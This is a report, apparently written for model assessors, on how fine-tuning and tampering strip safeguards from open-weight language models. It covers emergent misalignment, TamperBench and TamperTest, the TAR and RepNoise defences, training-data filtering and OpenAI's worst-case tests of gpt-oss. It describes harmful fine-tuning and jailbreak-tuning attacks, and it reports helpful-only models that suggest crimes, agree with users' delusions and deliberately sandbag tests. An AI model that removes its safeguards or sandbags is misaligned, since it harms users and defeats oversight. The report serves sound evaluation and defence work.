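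The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. Misalignment tended to increase with size, so testing a small version of a model could miss the problem in the large one.

Factors other than size also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which training on insecure code had no such effect on Qwen3-32B, while medical training data made about 42% of its answers misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial data raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour and found that the result can also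 depend on superficial features of the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied across questions, so a short list of questions can easily overstate or miss it.

None of these experiments establishes how much of a dataset must be flawed to cause the effect, so the size of the bank's risk remains unknown.

### A procedure for testing

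The variation between datasets, seeds and judges suggests a procedure with five steps.

1. Choose datasets that resemble what customers will use. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) selected the model families, training methods and datasets that appeared most often among Hugging Face models fine-tuned with low-cost methods such as LoRA. A host can use its own service records. General instructions belong in the set because they have weakened refusals so consistently, and so does a narrow dataset with flawed answers, to check for emergent misalignment.

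2. Hold the number of training steps constant when comparing datasets. A step is one update of the weights. With 8 examples per step, one pass over 1,600 examples takes 200 steps and one pass over 16,000 takes 2,000, so the larger dataset may look more dangerous only because the model trained for longer. A separate run should use the length and method that customers are likely to choose.

3. Train several copies with different seeds, and test each at every temperature that users can select. Fraser and colleagues used five seeds. Adding test questions does not replace this step. If a model fulfils 16% of harmful requests, a test with 500 of them has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, which is much smaller than the largest gaps between seeds.

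4. Measure refusal, the harmfulness of answers and general conduct separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and reports refusal, capability and coherence alongside them. Low coherence can reveal a model that seems safe only because its answers no longer make sense. Harmless requests are needed too, to catch a model that refuses too much. If a model writes out its reasoning, that text needs its own score, as in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

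5. Compare every copy with the untuned model, using the same questions, instructions, settings and judge. The last of these matters because rates from different judges are not interchangeable. For emergent misalignment, the comparison should also include a copy trained on a harmless version of the same data, such as secure code.

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant fine-tunes five copies on typical customer code, each with a different random seed. The copies fulfil 9%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 29% of harmful requests, while the untuned model fulfils 1%. The mean for the copies is 16%, the figure given earlier for the fine-tuned version. That version accounts for 25% of use, so it adds 4 percentage points to the average over revisions. A test with only one seed could have put its contribution anywhere from 2.25 to 7.25 points. The 29% copy is the relevant one for judging how bad an ordinary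 customer's model could become by accident, and a sixth seed might produce a worse one.

### Repairs during fine-tuning

One simple repair is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues (2023) added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, so more examples did not help further, and both rates were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

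Protecting the opening words of an answer worked better. Qi and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective to strongly discourage shifts in the first five tokens of an answer and weakly discourage later ones. Ordinary training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while constrained training raised it only to 3.2%. After training on database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it. The constraint barely changed performance on either task, but it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. The second model, Gemma, lost little safety under ordinary training, so it offers less of a test. A host can build this constraint into its fine-tuning service, but the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend it.

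Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and a training method designed to find weights less sensitive to small changes both reduced the early loss of refusals, but both gave less protection as the amount of data grew.

Stopping fine-tuning sooner may prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, an early copy had at least 90% of the task skill and no significant misalignment. They could not get such copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, but using a much lower learning rate, which makes each weight change smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

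Other evidence casts doubt on early stopping. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well. Schreiber and Goldstein's early copy of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A developer that relies on early stopping should therefore test the chosen copy with hostile prompts as well as neutral ones.

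### Repairs after fine-tuning

If the model still separates harmful from harmless requests internally, restoring refusals should be fairly easy, and Guo and colleagues found that training on a few safety examples could restore them. Even without retraining, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50%. The phrase would presumably spoil many harmless answers too, so this result is more useful as evidence about why refusals were lost than as a fix.

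Han and Takahashi compared three repairs that need no further training of the fine-tuned model. Their own method, Safety Direction Adapter, edits the derivative's weights to strengthen a safety pattern found in the original model, much like abliteration in reverse. RESTA adds a set of weight changes calculated from the original model and a copy with its safety training undone. SafetyLock adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs. The table gives the average change in points for the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives.

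| Repair | Safety | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |

All three raised average safety slightly above the original chat model's score, but SafetyLock greatly reduced usefulness. RESTA best balanced safety and usefulness for a product that must not turn away ordinary customers. Safety Direction Adapter's result may be somewhat inflated, because Han and Takahashi built it with other prompts from the same benchmarks they used to test it. The adapter also lowered the overall score of three of the eight derivatives. On the four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but cut acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points.

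Repairs for emergent misalignment have only partly worked. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B's activations towards honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%. Rao and colleagues found that most of the rapid recovery seen when retraining on good answers disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work on three repairs that left misalignment that certain contexts, some of them harmless, could still trigger. A repaired model can therefore pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its old training data, so the test should include such prompts.

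A repair may also be temporary. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats as an open question whether protections that hold at one point survive a long series of different updates.

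## Testing whether safeguards survive deliberate tampering

Customers who fine-tune a model on their own data weaken its refusals by accident, but someone who wants to remove its safeguards can try several methods and keep whichever works best. To estimate the worst case for an open-weight model, an assessor therefore has to attack copies of it. The same applies to a hosted model if theft of its weights is on the list of likely changes.

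### Why prompts alone give a lower bound

Red-teamers who only send prompts are looking for the worst answers that one fixed set of weights can produce. Anyone who downloads the weights can send the same prompts, but can also change the weights first. Prompt-only testing therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, which may be much greater.

Tampering tests can raise the lower bound on what an attacker could get a model to do, but they don't establish an upper bound, because a different attack might have worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this limitation of its own attacks.

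Tampering includes training a model on harmful material, training it to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak, editing or removing some of its weights, and altering its internal activity while it runs. Merging and compression can also weaken safeguards. Most research on tamper resistance has tested only fine-tuning, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

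Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, safeguards can only make tampering harder, and a good test measures how much time, data and skill an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds.

### How TamperBench works

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a standard set of attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Some were base models, which have had pre-training but little or no post-training. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had tried to make resistant to tampering. The test has four steps.

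1. Choose a threat. Two of the nine threats imitate customers who fine-tune on harmless data. Six train the model on harmful material in different ways, and one alters its internal activity without changing the weights.

2. Search for the most damaging settings. The result of an attack depends on choices such as how long to train and how large each weight change should be. An automated search tries 40 combinations for each pair of model and threat, which comes to 7,560 trials for the whole study.

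3. Score each resulting model for harmfulness and capability. The harmfulness score, called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer to a harmful request scores close to 1. The capability score is the share of correct answers to 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

4. Discard every trial in which capability fell by more than 10% relative to the model before tampering, and report the highest harmfulness score among the rest. A model that started with 45% correct answers must still get at least 40.5%.

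The harmfulness score is an average over answers of varying quality. A score of 0.85 does not mean that the model fulfilled 85% of requests, so an assessor cannot compare it directly with the refusal rates in the earlier tables.

### What the capability limit is for

The harmfulness judge assesses whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a badly damaged model can sometimes give answers that are both but wrong. Searching only for the highest harmfulness score will therefore sometimes pick a model that agrees to everything but can help with very little, which makes it less dangerous than its score suggests. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B under one attack answered only 18% of the capability questions correctly, down from 59%.

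The 10% limit is a judgement call. Allowing a 20% loss raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A real attacker might accept that loss if the model kept the one skill the attacker needed. The limit is also hard to apply precisely. For a model that starts at 45%, it allows a fall of 4.5 points, while the sampling error on 560 questions is about ±4 points. Using the same questions before and after reduces the error, but some trials near the limit will still pass or fail by chance.

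Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, are a fair proxy for other abilities. When they fell by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. None of these tests measures skill at dangerous tasks, which requires the capability estimates covered in the next section.

### What the attacks achieved

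All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Malicious attacks were far more effective than accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.85 after malicious attacks and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning.

The most damaging attack overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests that use a certain kind of jailbreak. It produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models, but its average of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.81 and 0.82 for plain training on harmful material. A defence that stopped one of these attacks would therefore leave others that work almost as well. Altering internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

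More limited experiments on two larger models found no evidence that size protects a model. With the same attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger than any of these, so the results are weaker evidence about them.

Post-training had opposite effects in the two main families. The table shows a second judge's average scores across the malicious threats. This judge is a small model fine-tuned for the purpose. Scores from the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, were higher but showed the same pattern.

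| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 family, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3 family, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 family, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base versions and gave poorer answers when they complied. The post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but wrote better answers to harmful requests. Post-training can therefore help an attacker, because it teaches a model to write useful answers as well as to refuse. Hossain and colleagues could not trace the difference to particular training methods, since the details of Qwen's safety training are not public. A developer that plans to publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model should test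 both.

The score before tampering matters too. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest results in the study, but it had already scored 0.64 beforehand. Its final score reflects both weak initial safeguards and how easily tampering removed them.

### How the defences did

Only two of the five ready-made defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did noticeably better than the undefended model. One, trained to process harmful and harmless requests in sharply different ways, scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but on average it gave no protection against malicious attacks. The other used TAR, described below, which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before tampering, that model answered only 18% of the capability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

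Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four left the average harmfulness score for malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' capability scores from around 40% to below 10%, and attackers could still raise average harmfulness to at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

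The researchers had used the settings recommended in the original papers, which may not suit every model, so they tuned two of the defences and tried again. Harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every case under a full-strength attack. The tuned defences did better against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B.

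A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service might try something like the weaker attack by hiding a little harmful data among ordinary examples. These defences may therefore be more useful to a host, which can limit training and inspect the data, than to the developer of an open-weight model.

### Following a model throughout an attack

A test that compares a model only before and after an attack misses how long the safeguards held. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune a model for 500 steps to bring back dangerous knowledge and test it every 100 steps. Their safety score is the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong. Their capability score is its average accuracy on three general tests. At each step t they multiply the two:

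TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

The product is high only if the model is safe and useful at the same moment. The overall measure, the tamper resistance integral (TRI), is the area under the curve of these products over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here T is the length of the attack. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, which implies that Dahlgren and Muhamed scale T to 1.

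Two hypothetical models both start at 0.7 on safety and end at 0.3, while their capability stays at 0.6. Model A is still at 0.7 after 400 steps, but model B has fallen to 0.3 by step 100. A before-and-after test gives the same results for both, whereas the TRI, with straight lines drawn between the test points, is about 0.40 for A and 0.20 for B. This difference matters if the likely attacker has little time or data. Safety and capability also sometimes recovered temporarily during the real attacks, so a single test at the end could measure a model at an unusually good or bad moment.

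Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, came first with a score of 0.358. The TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct came last, with 0.145 in the results table, though the text gives 0.161. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety score means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to give valid answers.

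Phi-3-Mini's first place points to a weakness in the measure. A model that never learned much hazardous biology gets a high safety score throughout the tampering, even if it has no safeguard. Small differences in the ranking also mean little, because each test had only 100 questions. Llama 3 scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activity during training, while the undefended comparison model scored 0.316 and was a different version, Llama 3.1. An assessor who uses the TRI should also publish the safety and capability curves and the step at which safety first crossed a preset level.

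### Tamper-resistant training

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, was an early attempt to build lasting safeguards into a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first trained a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, then rehearsed attacks on it. In each of 750 rounds, they simulated short fine-tuning attacks, measured how much dangerous knowledge came back, and adjusted the original weights so that similar attacks would recover less. The training minimised a sum of two terms:

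λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is low when the attack has failed, and L₂ is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The safeguard's success depended heavily on how the researchers defined a failed attack. Training the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible disrupted the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Training it to remain as uncertain as possible about dangerous text impeded the simulated attacker throughout.

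The first results looked strong. Before any defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly. After 26 different attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods. However, TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It improved refusals much less, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after tampering instead of 72.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported weak spots, including some attacks whose settings differed from those simulated in training. An average over 26 attacks can hide such weaknesses, which matter because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

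### Why later tests overturned durability claims

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to make its internal activity on harmful material resemble random noise. The original RepNoise paper had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

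The retest of RepNoise used the original researchers' model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which it shuffled with five different random seeds. At two of the training settings, the most successful of the five attacks made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR also failed under some seeds. Changing the fine-tuning software, its settings or the wording of the test prompts could also reverse a result.

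Random variation favours the attacker, who can rerun an attack and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A defence that holds in four runs out of five therefore gives little protection against an attacker with time to repeat the attack, though it may look good in a paper.

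Other defences have the same problem. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that developers test a defence against attacks similar to those they designed it to resist. They also have less incentive than outsiders to keep looking for an attack that works.

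Qi and colleagues (2025) recommend narrower claims about safeguards, which they compare to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Anyone making a claim about a model should likewise state which attacks the testers used, how long they ran them and how many times they tried.

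### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Refusal training and TAR both start from a model that has already learned dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They tested this on hazardous biology, using fairly harmless expert questions as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents in the training data. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Another version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

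The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, then fine-tuned them on biology papers related to the material the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best defences added after pre-training withstood. They showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material.

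A plausible explanation is that a filtered model has much less knowledge for an attacker to recover. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a short attack can make it available again. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, which takes suitable data and enough expertise to choose it.

Filtering has several gaps:

- **Information supplied by the user.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information in a document or search result. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.
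- **Tendencies.** Removing toxic text from training data has not reliably produced models that resist being made toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to comply needs no precise knowledge.
- **Skills with good and bad uses.** Attacking and defending computer systems draw on much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

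The first gap may matter less than it seems, because someone who has already found the right document could read it themselves. But a model with expert knowledge may be better at finding and combining sources than a model without it, just as a human expert would be. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Even 10,000 steps require only modest computing power. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which a skilled developer can easily rent. Data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering is therefore likely to hold back skilled individuals more than well-resourced actors with private data, at least until one of those actors publishes a retrained model.

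The evidence for filtering is also narrower than the evidence against refusal training. The models were small by current standards, had no chat training and answered mostly multiple-choice questions. Attacks on the models' internal activity recovered some performance on those questions, though not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Results may also depend on how a developer filters. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, in which filtering was ineffective.

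A developer can add TAR to a finished model, but filtering has to happen before or during pre-training and covers only the hazards the developer thought of at the time. Filtering has the better evidence for keeping specialised knowledge out of a new model. The test results give little reason to rely on any defence added to an existing model to stop a determined attacker.

### Which developers publish tampering tests

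Very few developers reported tampering tests as of October 2025. Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most model downloads on Hugging Face and examined the documentation for each one's most popular language model released that year. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. It published a separate paper on its tests of gpt-oss, which included malicious fine-tuning to raise the model's capability.

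| Developer | Model | Reported tampering tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Google | Gemma 3 | No |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Yes, in a separate paper |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-Nano | No |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | No |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | No |
| LG AI Research | EXAONE-Deep | No |
| GSAI-ML | LLaDA-8B | No |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 | No |

None of the ten reported training its model to resist tampering, although six mentioned selecting training data for safety. The survey's six image and video models had no reported tampering tests either. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found no public sign that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what happens after someone removes the safeguards.

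These findings cover only published tests, and developers may run others that they don't publish. The findings also predate every model released in 2026. Z.AI has since helped publish the framework by Tse and colleagues, but an assessor should still ask for the results of tests on the model in question.

Those results are useful only if they include enough detail for an outsider to repeat the attacks under controlled access. A developer could publish the kinds of threat, the number of trials and seeds, the judge, the capability limit, and the harmfulness and capability scores before and after tampering, but withhold the exact data and settings that worked best. Reporting the worst result alongside the average would show whether an attack succeeded even though the average looks safe.

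## Estimating how capable a modified model could become

A model with its refusals removed will help with harmful tasks, but the danger also depends on how good its help is. An assessor can estimate this by building the most dangerous version they can and testing it. That version uses only today's methods, so the assessor also needs a safety margin between the measured result and the danger threshold to allow for future improvements in tools, scaffolds and training.

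### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger of the two models to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

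The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests, and it ended up refusing almost none. They trained another on biology with a web browser, and a third on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. They compared these versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

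| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |

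The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20% on the written answers, but on protocol errors it did not reach 54%, the score at the 80th percentile of experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The most dangerous versions did about as well as o3 on these, on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing refusals did not help. 74% of the time, the fine-tuned model did not try its browser. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too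 soon. A better scaffold might fix some of these without any new hacking knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple.

They also tried more training examples and several ways of using extra computing, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that retrying each professional challenge could raise the success rate to 75%, but only with 367 attempts per challenge. A well-resourced attacker could do that privately, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

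### How the results affected the release

According to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The fine-tuned model was generally less capable than o3, which was below the High level, and it offered little that people could not already get from other open-weight models. OpenAI also considers likely threats and available safeguards when making such decisions.

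The team did not have the capacity to give every model the same extra training, so it tested the other open-weight models as they were. This would tend to exaggerate any lead gpt-oss had, which makes the small lead the team found more reassuring. But small leads can add up. If each of five releases raises the best available score by 3 points, that score rises by 15 points in total, even though no single release looks important. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute capability as well as what it adds.

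The study also offers some evidence about filtering training data. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets. It had not done the same for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests once both had learned to comply. Restoring the missing data might therefore not help an attacker much. This is weak evidence against the effectiveness of the more thorough filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, because a model can still learn most of what a dataset contains from half of it.

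In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, apparently written in early 2025, a former OpenAI employee argued that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for particular dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. The gpt-oss study provides evidence that OpenAI did this for one model.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

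The released gpt-oss scored about 0% on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. A version without refusals could outscore experts, so the released model's score alone is a misleading measure of its knowledge. Developers therefore often test dangerous capabilities on a "helpful-only" version, which they train to comply with every request.

The result with safeguards is still worth reporting, because it describes what most users of a hosted model can get it to do. Suppose the coding assistant completes 2% of a set of test attacks with its safeguards on and 30% with them off. An ordinary customer can expect a success rate of about 2%, but someone who steals the weights can expect 30%. If its successor completes 2% with safeguards and 55% without, the safeguards work as well as before, but a failure would do far more harm. Publishing only the 2% figure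 for each model would hide that increase in risk.

### Side effects of removing refusals

A helpful-only version can differ from the original in more than its refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five such models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and found several problems:

- The Sonnet 4.5 version still refused many harmful requests.
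- Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B, suggested crimes to users who had asked harmless questions.
- Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions.
- Most kept helping with harmful requests even when their instructions told them to refuse.

The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 also "sandbagged", or deliberately did worse, much more often than the ordinary model. The test gives a model a goal and information suggesting that a high arithmetic score would interfere with it. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the setup as a test and rejected it, so the difference may partly reflect how readily each version spots a test. Most of the other helpful-only versions sandbagged no more than their originals.

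The researchers then trained three models to comply with harmful requests and saw many of the same problems. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not cause serious misalignment, so the harmful examples were probably responsible. The researchers reduced most of the problems by using a written description of how a helpful-only model behaves to teach the models that character consistently. But the versions also trained on invented documents about this character sandbagged more than the others.

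Leftover refusals and sandbagging make a capability score too low. An assessor should count refusals separately from wrong answers and compare the original and helpful-only versions on the same harmless tasks. If the helpful-only coding assistant does worse than the original at ordinary programming, its hacking score is probably too low. The assessor should also test general conduct on the version people will use, since a helpful-only version can be misaligned in ways the product is not.

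### Compute-equivalent gain

Even a well-made dangerous version will become outdated as people find better ways to use the same weights. A reader of the essay on testing the most capable versions pointed out that a model's most capable version does not yet exist on the day of its release.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for later improvements, which they called compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score only with the help of a new tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach that score, then:

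CEG = C′ / C

One of their examples is a method for choosing the best of many answers to mathematics problems. It used a checking model trained on examples in which people had marked each step, not only the final result. The method raised the score by about 8 percentage points. Without it, a larger model trained with about 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points more than the smaller one. If each additional point requires the same multiple of compute, the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

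Often the data gave only a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. Toolformer gained almost nothing on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

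Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, although some methods needed about 100 times as much compute for each answer. A developer's advantage in training compute therefore does little to stop others from improving its model.

To turn a CEG into a margin, an assessor needs to know how scores rise with training compute. Suppose that scores on a dangerous task rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the assessor expects later improvements to have a combined CEG of 20. The margin is then 10 × log₁₀(20), or about 13 points. If a model that scores 60% would be dangerous, the assessor should treat any model that scores above 47% as potentially dangerous.

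This calculation is only as accurate as the gain the assessor puts into it. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' results, and people who propose a method tend to publish the tests on which it did best. Where more training hardly helps, the estimates become absurdly large, such as a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of methods on a mathematics test. The measure does not work when no model could do the task without tools, as with many tasks for agents. An assessor also cannot safely multiply gains together, because improvements that help with the same task probably overlap.

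Davidson and colleagues also suggest a simpler margin, which is to lower the success rate at which a model counts as capable of a dangerous task. A developer could set that rate at only 10% of attempts, as Anthropic did in 2023.

### METR's experiments with GPT-4

The evaluation organisation METR published a more direct estimate in March 2024. Its researchers tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers, answering hard science questions and building simple web services, and measured how much the results improved with later work.

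| Version of GPT-4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| After pre-training only, with a simple scaffold | 5% |
| After OpenAI's post-training, same scaffold | 30% |
| After METR's improvements to the scaffold | 38% |

In METR's best scaffold, OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and instructions, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised performance by another 8 points, but the rise was not statistically significant. Two popular scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so connecting a model to an existing agent scaffold does not guarantee a good test of its ability.

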